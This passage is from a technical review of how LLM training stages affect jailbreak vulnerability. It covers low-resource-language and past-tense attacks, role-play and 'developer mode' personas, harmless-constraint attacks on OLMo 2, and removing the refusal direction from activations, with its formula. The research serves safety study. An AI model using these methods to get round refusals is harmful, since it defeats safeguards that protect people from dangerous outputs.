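| Meta's chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% | 32% | 21% |

The base model's harmful rate was only 3 points higher in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The gap was 13 points after SFT, 12 after RLHF and 21 in Meta's chat model. Tuning therefore created most of the gap, by making the model safer in some languages than in others.

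Shen and colleagues attribute the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages to the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. The gap appeared even though their own safety training data covered every language equally, so a lack of safety data in rare languages doesn't explain it. The reward model's accuracy gives some support to the pretraining explanation, since it picked the better of two answers only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance. Its accuracy was also low in high-resource languages, at 63.3%, which may be why RLHF undid part of the improvement from SFT.

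Their other piece of evidence is weaker. They repeated SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining didn't narrow the gap between them.

The last two columns of the table show that the attack needed a model good enough to understand the language. Meta's chat model gave relevant answers to 91% of requests in high-resource languages but only 37% in low-resource ones. Harmful answers made up a smaller share of all its answers in low-resource languages, so an attacker would have gained nothing by translating. GPT-4 gave relevant answers to 65–82% of low-resource requests and harmful answers to roughly 18–27% of all low-resource requests, compared with at most 2% in high-resource languages.

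The figures for Llama are rough. The researchers used machine translation in both directions, which must have introduced some errors. The 35.6% for Meta's chat model is also surprisingly high, since Meade and colleagues got no harmful answers from it with plain English requests from the same collection.

More recent work suggests that tuned models can often recognise harm in languages where they fail to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three instruction-tuned models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. A direction in the models' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in high-resource languages also separated them in low-resource ones. But scores along this direction were lower overall in low-resource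 languages, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models usually refuse. Some of the missing refusals may have been irrelevant answers, as with Llama 2, but the result makes it unlikely that the models completely failed to understand the requests.

Translation alone now does little against some newer models. In tests reported in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), only a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of translated requests (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). The choice of language affected how often the models wrote nonsense or missed the point, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful answers.

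### Past-tense rewording

Refusal can fail on plain English requests as well as on ciphers and rare languages. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) got models to answer harmful requests by rewording them as questions about the past. For example, a demand for burglary instructions becomes a question about how burglars used to get into houses. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 JailbreakBench requests 20 times, and counted the attack on a request as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the answers unsafe. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

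| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2, trained to resist GCG suffixes | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Rephrasing a harmful request as a question about the past worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time with a single attempt, though allowing twenty attempts makes the attack look stronger. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had mostly failed to understand Base64-encoded requests, was nearly as vulnerable as GPT-4o. R2D2's training against adversarial suffixes evidently didn't protect it against past-tense requests.

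Some of these successes are less serious than the rates suggest, because a reasonable answer to a question about history may contain little that an attacker could use. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the same attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. On o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, but the researchers noticed that many answers were too general to be of much use.

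They offer two possible reasons why past-tense requests work better than future-tense ones. The safety training data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or the models may treat historical questions as more innocent. The second tendency could come partly from pretraining, since encyclopaedias and news reports often describe crimes in the past tense.

Fine-tuning on the missing examples taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and on ordinary conversations. They tested it on the other 50 requests and on harmless requests about similar topics.

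| Share of past-tense refusals in the data | Past-tense ASR | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The 2% mixture is the most convincing evidence for a gap in the safety data, because the attack lost two thirds of its effect and wrong refusals rose by only 3 points. With larger shares, the attack weakened partly because the model refused more requests of every kind. If a gap is the whole explanation, a base model should answer past-tense and direct requests about equally often. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested only finished chat models, so this remains a prediction.

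### Role-play

Base models can write in a character's voice because they are trained on novels, scripts and forum games. Taking on a role at a user's request, and keeping to it for the rest of the answer, depends more on instruction-following. Role-play attacks probably use both abilities, which makes them harder to assign to a training stage than cipher attacks.

Even an ordinary role can make a model easier to jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave tuned models ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, then measured how the success rate of jailbreaks changed. Casting the model as a philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 points, while casting it as a performance engineer, whose job is to speed up code, lowered it by 10. The tutor prompt may have had this effect partly because it encourages open-ended discussion of ethics, but the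 researchers found no simple feature of the prompts that explained the results.

A model may refuse a role-play prompt because of the role or because of the request. The harmless question about unicorns helps to separate these causes. Claude v1.3 failed to answer it under AIM, so it seems to have refused because of the role. Under another popular prompt, which asks for the output of an imaginary "developer mode", it answered the unicorn question and refused all the harmful requests, which is better evidence that it could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack on Claude failed, but their full results include three harmful answers to a version of the developer-mode prompt that adds a rant.

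### A harmless formatting constraint in OLMo 2

Preference training can create the habit that an attack exploits. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an example in OLMo 2 7B. The model's SFT and DPO checkpoints both nearly always refuse a plain harmful request. If the user adds a harmless constraint, such as a 50-word limit, the SFT checkpoint still refuses but the DPO checkpoint sometimes complies.

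The test used 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations, each combining a harmful request with a constraint. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 100 times, and GPT-5 mini judged the answers for harm. The SFT model's rate of harmful answers was close to zero with or without the constraint. With the constraint, the DPO model's rate was 7.63%, and the 32B DPO model's reached 25%.

A model can refuse in 50 words, so it can obey the constraint without complying with the rest of the request. In refusal suppression, by contrast, the attacker forbids the usual wording of a refusal. Something in the DPO data must have made the model more likely to comply when a request came with a constraint.

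To find it, Xiao and Aranguri looked for training pairs that pushed the model in the direction in which its behaviour had changed. For a prompt x that the SFT model answered with r₀ and the DPO model with r₁, they fed both answers through the SFT model and took the difference between its average activations, written ā:

v(x) = ā(x, r₁) − ā(x, r₀)

They did the same for each of the 378,341 preference pairs d, using the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻:

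v(d) = ā(x_d, y⁺) − ā(x_d, y⁻)

They averaged v(x) over 150 prompts that only the DPO model with the constraint had answered harmfully. They then ranked the training pairs by the cosine similarity between v(d) and that average, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

In many of the top pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred answer complied, and the rejected answer refused. Some of the harm is fairly mild. In one pair, the preferred answer was an insult in mock-medieval English. These pairs arose unintentionally when the developers collected answers from 20 models and had GPT-4o grade them, because GPT-4o sometimes gave the highest grade to an answer that complied.

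Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Harmful answers with a constraint |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap preferred and rejected answers in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all pairs with answers from four over-represented models | 1.17% |

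The cleanest of these tests removed the highest-ranked pairs. This cut harmful answers by more than 60%, while the model's score for following precise instructions, such as formatting constraints, stayed about the same (71.7, against 70.9 before). Instruction-following may be necessary for this attack, but the preference labels caused most of the model's weakness to it.

Swapping the labels of the bad pairs worked better still, but swapping random labels also helped, so part of the gain isn't specific to the bad pairs. Swapping the bad pairs' labels also lowered the model's score in school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.2%. The last row involves far more data than the others because its four models (two versions of InternLM 2.5, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o) supplied the preferred answer in nearly a quarter of all pairs. The researchers don't report the effect of dropping four models at random.

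A small number of preference pairs may cause much of the effect. Xiao and Aranguri used a language model to rank pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. Removing the top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, lowered the rate to 3.48%.

The SFT model already had some potential for this behaviour. Adding the averaged direction to its activations raised its rate of harmful answers on constrained requests from zero to 29%, with little effect on requests without a constraint. Whether any of this potential comes from pretraining is unknown, because the experiments didn't include the base model.

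Bad labels could also explain why DPO weakened resistance to role-play in Tülu 3, where GPT-4o graded the answers too, without a criterion for harmlessness. Xiao and Aranguri found a similar change in Olmo 3 7B. On one group of harmful role-play prompts, the SFT model gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 70.0%. They picked these prompts from a cluster in which DPO had changed the model's behaviour, so the average effect on role-play is probably smaller. They also didn't retrain Olmo 3 with different data to test whether bad labels caused the change. Many of its preference pairs simply favour a large model's answer over a small one's, so if mislabelled pairs did cause it, GPT-4o's grading can't be their only source.

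### Telling inability from caution

A low success rate on a base model is ambiguous for most of these attacks. The best check is to give the model a harmless task in the same format. In this invented example, a researcher sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in Base64 to three checkpoints of one model.

| Checkpoint (invented data) | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered | Harmful as a share of harmless |
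|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| SFT | 70% | 28% | 40% |
| DPO | 75% | 15% | 20% |

The base model looks the safest of the three by the raw rate but the least safe by the last column, which estimates how often each model answers a harmful request that it can handle. The base model's estimate is close to worthless because it rests on two answers out of a possible four, so this attack is not a usable measure of the base model's caution.

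The test should use several harmless requests that match the harmful ones in length and difficulty. Claude v1.3 got the unicorn question wrong in Base64, but it could read the encoding, since it gave harmful answers to 38% of the Base64 requests and unclear answers to only 6%. Refusals should also be compared with answers to harmless requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of Base64 requests when it was free to answer in plain text, although it couldn't answer the harmless question in that format. It may have recognized an alarming word or two, or it may refuse odd-looking messages in general.

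A base model that fails the harmless task may lack the capability the attack needs, or it may only lack the habit of following instructions. To find out which, the researcher could put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as Base64 questions about wine stains with their answers. If the base model then answers a new harmless question correctly, it could already read Base64 and only needed examples of the task. But Dai and Patel found that harmless examples can themselves change how often a model complies with harmful requests, so the plain requests used for comparison should come after the same examples.

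## Removing the refusal direction at each training stage

Removing the refusal direction changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The request stays in plain English, which largely avoids the problem of telling whether a model that fails to comply is unable to or is being cautious. Researchers can repeat this at every checkpoint to see when a removable mechanism for refusing first appears.

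### Computing and removing the direction

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi and colleagues. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a chat model, recorded the activations at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, and took the difference between the two averages:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

To remove this direction, they scaled r to a length of 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted from each activation h the part of it that lay along r̂:

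h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

They did this at every layer and every token. They chose r by trying candidates from many layers and token positions and keeping the most effective one.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, rather than the thousands in a real model, harmless requests average (1, 2) and harmful ones average (4, 6). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request has the activation (5, 5), its dot product with r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the operation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The same operation moves both averages to (−0.32, 0.24), so harmful and harmless requests no longer differ on average, but any differences at right angles to r remain.

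Subtracting all of r from every activation also stops refusals, but it does more damage than projection. In the example, it would move the harmless average from (1, 2) to (−2, −2), where ordinary activations may never lie. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, both methods cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. The model's loss on its own ordinary answers rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with projection and to 0.441 with subtraction. Projection also had little effect on most models' scores for general knowledge and school mathematics, so general damage is unlikely to explain the lost refusals.

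Adding r to the activations makes a chat model refuse harmless requests. Removal tests whether a model needs the direction to refuse, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal, so a direction can pass only one of the two tests.

### Five checkpoints of OLMo 2

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) applied the removal test to five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base, SFT, DPO, first RLVR and final Instruct models. At each checkpoint, Labunets computed a new direction from the activations at the point where the answer begins, then used WildGuard to count refusals on 60 harmful AdvBench prompts before and after removing it.

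The base model refused few of the prompts, and removing the refusal direction had a negligible effect on it. The SFT, DPO, RLVR and final models refused nearly all of the prompts. Removing the direction reduced refusals in the SFT model, and reduced them substantially more in the other three.

The result for the base model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model rarely refused even before the direction was removed. Adding the direction to the base model would have been more informative. Labunets concludes only that the method found no direction worth attacking in the base model, which may still refuse through some other mechanism.

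The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both models refused nearly everything before the removal. The SFT model's refusal direction was already closely aligned with the final model's and had a similar length, so DPO doesn't seem to have created a new one. Perhaps DPO made refusal depend more on the existing direction. It may also have made refusals easier to overturn in general, which would fit the results from Tülu 3, where DPO weakened resistance to role-play.

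But the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one stage, as Labunets warns. The experiment also covers only one small model, and it tested each direction on the same 60 prompts used to find it, which favours the attacker.

Labunets also proposes a way in which SFT could concentrate refusal in one direction. When a model trains on a refusal that begins with token t, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the last layer's activation is

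g = Wp − w_t

Here w_t is the output vector for t, and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the probabilities p that the model gives them. Training moves the activation against g, and so towards w_t. If most refusals in the data begin with the same word, training moves the activations for very different harmful requests towards the same vector. Chat models do rely on a few stock openings when they refuse, as Qi and colleagues found with Llama 2 Chat and Gemma.

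Measurements on the final OLMo model partly fit this account. Small training steps towards a refusal moved its middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other text moved them the opposite way. But the model had already learned to refuse, so the measurements can't show how the direction first arose.

Labunets tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning copies of the final model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different first tokens in the training refusals ranged from one to 16 across copies. When compared just after each had reached a refusal rate of at least 60%, the copies trained with more varied first tokens were less affected by removing one direction. So the wording of refusals in the training data can influence how easily an attacker can stop a model from refusing, though these copies may have been extending an existing mechanism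 to a new subject.

### Whether the direction predates chat training

Arditi and colleagues argue that the refusal direction already exists in base models. They extracted the direction from each of four chat models and measured how strongly the corresponding base model's activations pointed along it. The values were high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers conclude that safety fine-tuning repurposes an existing representation.

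However, a base model could represent a request as harmful without any tendency to refuse it, since it has to predict different words after a question about burglary than after one about baking. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. In this test, they only observed the base models' activations and didn't test the effect of changing them.

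In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction for each of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. They then removed the base model's direction from the two later models on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

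| Intervention | Base | Tülu 3 SFT | Meta's Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no change | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, base direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmful, SFT direction removed | – | 79% | 36% |
| Harmful, Instruct direction removed | – | – | 1% |
| Harmless requests, no change | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, base direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| Harmless, SFT direction added | – | 100% | 98% |
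| Harmless, Instruct direction added | – | – | 100% |

Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction almost eliminated its refusals, while removing the base model's direction from it barely changed them. The base direction also had a low cosine similarity with the other two (identical directions would score 1). Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction.

The first column weakens that conclusion. Removing the base direction hardly reduced refusals even in the base model, from 21% to 17%, so the method may not have found the mechanism behind those refusals. If so, it is unsurprising that removing the same direction failed in the Instruct model, whatever post-training had changed. The researchers also took the base direction from the fourth-last token of a plain template and the Instruct direction from the last token of Meta's chat template, so some of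 the difference between the directions may come from where they were measured.

Their results differed between two other families. In Gemma 2 9B's chat model, removing the base model's refusal direction lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B's chat model, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues count both as failures to transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the Qwen figure. If Qwen's base model saw chat-like text in pretraining, it may have already learned some of what models in other families appear to learn during chat training.

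In the Tülu column, removing the SFT model's own refusal direction eliminated only a fifth of its refusals, which supports Labunets's finding that refusal after SFT was hard to eliminate by removing one direction. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced the Instruct model's internal tendency to refuse. But Meta didn't build its Instruct model from the Tülu SFT model. The two share only a base model, so differences in their SFT data could explain the gap just as well.

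Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, made a more precise measurement in Olmo 3 7B, computing a direction from the same kind of contrast in the base and Instruct models. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155, with a 95% interval from 0.147 to 0.162. For random directions with a matching pattern of variance, the similarity was below 0.070 in 95% of cases. The measured similarity is about twice that threshold, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

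Reblitz-Richardson repeatedly split the 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in half, and the halves gave almost identical directions, so noisy estimates don't explain the low similarity. Over 13 checkpoints from the last part of pretraining, the precursor settled into its final form, but its similarity to the Instruct direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so it wasn't gradually turning into that direction.

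For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a small group of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. By the end of pretraining, these had a similarity of 0.999 with their final form. Their similarity after SFT, 0.757, is a fairer comparison with 0.155 because it also spans the change from base to chat model. SFT rotated the moral directions by about 40 degrees, whereas the precursor and the Instruct refusal direction are about 81 degrees apart. Chat training evidently affected refusal in a way that it didn't affect the model's representations in general.

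These findings are easier to reconcile if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps. Pretraining could teach a model to recognise harmful requests, and chat training could then connect that recognition to refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the later layers. If Arditi and colleagues were mostly observing the base models' recognition of harm, their result is compatible with chat training having built most of the refusal mechanism.

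Models seem to vary in how much of their earlier knowledge this mechanism uses. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. In Olmo 3, swapping the moral content reproduced only about a quarter of the full effect on refusal, and most of that quarter came through a single harm direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar swap reproduced 85%. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but left Olmo's almost unchanged. The Olmo test used only 42 pairs of requests, so the contrast needs replication.

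Pretraining can also influence refusal in ways that don't show up until preference training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, six models that differed in their late pretraining text refused about equally often after SFT, but their refusal rates diverged under the same DPO recipe.

### Why a direction can work in one model and fail in another

The 2024 experiment on refusals in base models showed that directions from chat models can make base models refuse. Directions from base models, however, often fail in chat models. Similarity between the directions can't explain this asymmetry by itself, because their cosine is the same in both cases, so the directions must affect the two models differently.

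In another invented example, the first number in an activation measures how harmful a request looks, and the second measures the model's tendency to refuse. Both models refuse when the second number is above 3. In the base model, harmful requests average (6, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so its direction is (6, 0). In the chat model, just before the answer, harmful requests average (1, 6) and harmless ones (0, 0), so its direction is (1, 6). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.16, close to the value for Olmo 3.

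Removing the base direction from the chat model's (1, 6) leaves (0, 6), and the model still refuses. Adding the chat direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (1, 6), and the base model also refuses. The refusal direction therefore transfers from the chat model to the base model, but not the other way.

This example assumes that the base model can already turn the second number into a refusal. This is plausible because base models complete refusals fluently when given the opening words. Adding a chat direction may mainly make those words likely.

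Adding a direction is also a weak test of whether a model normally uses it to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, and adding any of them made models refuse more, even on harmless requests. A chat model's direction could therefore make a base model refuse even if the base model does not normally use it.

Removal can also transfer only one way because chat models usually refuse much more firmly than base models. If a base model refuses by a narrow margin, as Qwen and Gemma may have done in the 2024 experiment, a small disturbance may be enough to stop it from refusing. In a chat model whose refusal signal lies entirely along its own direction, removing another direction with a cosine similarity of 0.155 takes away only 0.155², or 2.4%, of that signal.

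### What remains when refusal is off

Most of this evidence suggests that chat training builds the working refusal mechanism, largely during SFT, from what the model learned in pretraining. The evidence doesn't explain why a model complies when a jailbreak gets past that mechanism.

After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model refused 1% of harmful requests, and their safety classifier judged 15% of its answers safe and the rest unsafe. The published examples are fluent and well organised, like a chat assistant's replies. Removing the direction doesn't remove the knowledge and the tendency to continue text that the model acquired in pretraining, or the tendency to answer requests that it acquired in SFT, so the operation can't show which of these produced the harmful answers.

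As with prefilling, comparing the rate of harmful answers across checkpoints would be more informative. If the SFT or DPO model gave harmful answers more often than the base model after the refusal direction was removed, that would suggest helpfulness training was responsible, provided the base model's incoherent answers don't explain the difference. Labunets's stage comparison counted refusals, so it can't show whether the rate of harmful answers differs in this way.

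Text-based jailbreaks can also suppress refusal without changing the weights. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat with 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, partly by shifting the relevant components' attention from the request towards the suffix. Random suffixes of the same length left the activations high. The model may still have represented the requests as harmful, because earlier work found that suffixes leave representations of harmfulness largely unchanged. *HARC* suggests that some successful jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model recognises the request as harmful.

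Even a harmless change of format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations pointed less strongly along the refusal direction when the model had to choose a letter than when it refused an open-ended question. In Qwen3 8B, the difference was small and only suggestive. Removing the direction hardly changed the probability of the correct letter, so refusal had apparently not been lowering it.

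Llama might choose a letter because letter answers follow exam questions in its pretraining data, because chat training taught it to obey formatting instructions, or because its safety data contained few multiple-choice questions. In each case, its activations would show little refusal.

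## Separating the training algorithm from the safety data

Released checkpoints rarely show why a model became easier or harder to jailbreak, because the safety data and the amount of training usually change along with the algorithm. Finished models from different companies can also differ in their base models and adversarial prompts. For example, several of the preference-trained models that resisted suffixes in Meade and colleagues' tests had also gone through extensive red-teaming. Changing only the SFT safety data is enough to change which prompts jailbreak a model.

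### A two-by-two design

To separate the effects of the training algorithm and the safety data, a researcher needs at least four models. For example, she could make four copies of one base model and train two with SFT and two with preference training. In each pair, one copy's safety data would contain only plain harmful requests, while the other's would also include jailbreak prompts. She would then run the same suffix attack on all four.

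| ASR under attack (invented) | Plain harmful requests only | Jailbreak prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60% | 20% |
| Preference training | 50% | 12% |

Most of the drop in ASR from 60% in the top left cell to 12% in the bottom right comes from adding jailbreak prompts to the safety data. Adding them lowers the ASR by 40 points under SFT and 38 under preference training, while changing only the algorithm lowers it by 10 points with plain requests and 8 with jailbreak prompts. Published comparisons often contain only the top left and bottom right cells, because a developer who can afford preference training can usually afford red-teaming too. This makes preference training appear responsible for the drop.

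The gap between the two diagonal cells always equals the average effect of the algorithm plus the average effect of the data, here 9 and 39 points. Anyone who has only those two cells knows the sum but not how it divides. All three of these invented cases would look identical:

| Invented case | SFT, plain | SFT, jailbreaks added | Preference, plain | Preference, jailbreaks added | Average effect of algorithm | Average effect of data |
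|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data do most of the work | 60% | 20% | 50% | 12% | 9 points | 39 points |
| Algorithm does most of the work | 60% | 50% | 20% | 12% | 39 points | 9 points |
| Each needs the other | 60% | 58% | 56% | 12% | 25 points | 23 points |

It is quite plausible that preference training helps against jailbreaks only if its data include them, because otherwise the model has no bad answers to jailbreaks to learn from.

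A comparison of SFT and DPO cannot fully match their training data, because SFT learns from a request and a good answer, whereas DPO also needs a bad answer. A researcher can give both methods the same requests, the same good answers and the same number of updates, but only DPO will also train on the bad answers.

### SFT, reasoning chains and ORPO from the same base models

The experiment closest to this design is in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which compares three ways of training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. SFT uses 16,000 harmless instructions from the public Alpaca collection and 4,000 requests from the BeaverTails safety dataset. Reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT) uses the same loss, but each example answer starts with an explanation, written by GPT-4o, of why the request is safe or harmful.

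Their third method was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines SFT and preference training in one step. In outline, it minimises

−log π(y⁺|x) − λ · log σ( log [ odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x) ] ), where odds(y|x) = π(y|x) / (1 − π(y|x))

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer y⁺. The second rewards the model for making that answer more likely than the rejected one, y⁻. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model π₀, so a developer can apply it directly to a base model.

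Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, and 420 from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT set has 60 plain requests and 60 prompts for each of six attacks: a demand for a cheerful opening, a "do anything now" persona, role-play, a request for an encyclopaedia article, ROT13 and text without vowels. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest prompts that each model refused, with refusals identified by matching a list of phrases.

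| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
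| Qwen3 8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO did best on WildJailbreak for every model, by a wide margin. The SFT models refused more harmless prompts and still complied with more attacks, so blanket refusal doesn't explain ORPO's advantage. SFT left Llama especially vulnerable to role-play (65%) and to demands for a cheerful opening (56.7%), while ORPO blocked nearly all attacks of both kinds.

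This result is weaker evidence for preference training than it looks, because the SFT and ORPO models trained on different data, although the paper describes the data as fixed across methods. ORPO needs rejected answers, which the SFT set lacked, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 BeaverTails requests with the original dataset and obtained 11,179 training prompts. Some of these are probably the same requests with different pairs of answers. Nguyen and colleagues don't mention adding any Alpaca instructions to this set. If they added none, then over three passes the SFT models saw 12,000 safety examples among 60,000, while the ORPO models saw about 33,500 examples, all of them safety examples. The ORPO models would then have had fewer updates in total (about 260, against 470) but nearly three times as much safety training. The comparison therefore changes both the algorithm and the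 safety data, which puts it close to the diagonal of the two-by-two table.

The missing instructions might also have made the ORPO models less capable. On 200 multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the Llama model scored 35.5% after SFT and 28.5% after ORPO. Gemma dropped from about 53% to 45%. A model that is worse at exam questions may also be worse at writing useful harmful answers, although this can hardly explain Gemma's fall from 44.2% to 3.4%.

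Ra-SFT keeps the SFT loss but changes what the examples contain, so comparing it with SFT isolates the effect of the data. It cut Llama's StrongREJECT rate from 34.3% to 6.7%, closing most of the gap to ORPO's 1.2%. On WildJailbreak it barely helped Llama and didn't help Qwen. One published transcript suggests that disguised requests can pass the model's safety reasoning. Llama's reasoning classified a disguised request for political misinformation as creative writing and therefore safe, and the model complied.

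Qwen had the same pattern of weaknesses before any of this training. Its base model had an ASR above 70% on both ROT13 and text without vowels, while the other five groups, including the plain requests, averaged below 20%. After ORPO, text without vowels still worked 18.3% of the time and accounted for 11 of the 16 remaining successes. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining taught it to refuse readable requests but not encoded ones. The judge may also have mistaken some garbled output for harm, since 70% would be a surprisingly high success rate for an 8B base model reading ciphers.

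### Refusal directions after the three methods

Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model at each layer, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods moved this direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. In every model family, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions was still 0.72 in the late layers.

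SFT and ORPO gave Gemma similar refusal directions but very different resistance to jailbreaks (44.2% and 3.4% on WildJailbreak, respectively). Where the direction points therefore doesn't clearly explain why ORPO was more robust. In OLMo 2, the directions after SFT and in the final model were also closely aligned, but removing them had different effects.

The Ra-SFT direction may differ partly because, after reading a harmful request, a Ra-SFT model is about to start writing its reasoning, while an SFT model is about to apologise. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama version of Ra-SFT often refused plainly harmful requests without writing reasoning first, and its direction differed too.

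Nguyen and colleagues also steered the activations of two models away from refusal. Gemma's ORPO model then refused 20.4% of the harmless prompts instead of 31.6%, and its ASR on 250 WildJailbreak prompts rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen's SFT model, wrong refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but the ASR rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. Gemma's ORPO model seems to have had more resistance than it needed to withstand most of these jailbreaks. These were single runs, however, and the two models differ in both family and training method.

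The study's confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. Even a single Gemma ORPO checkpoint switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts when the same evaluation was repeated.

### Training a finished chat model on harmless tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives. They started with models that already refused harmful requests, mainly Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and trained them on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and legal questions. Their results therefore show how fast each objective erodes safety rather than how well it teaches safe behavior. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens.

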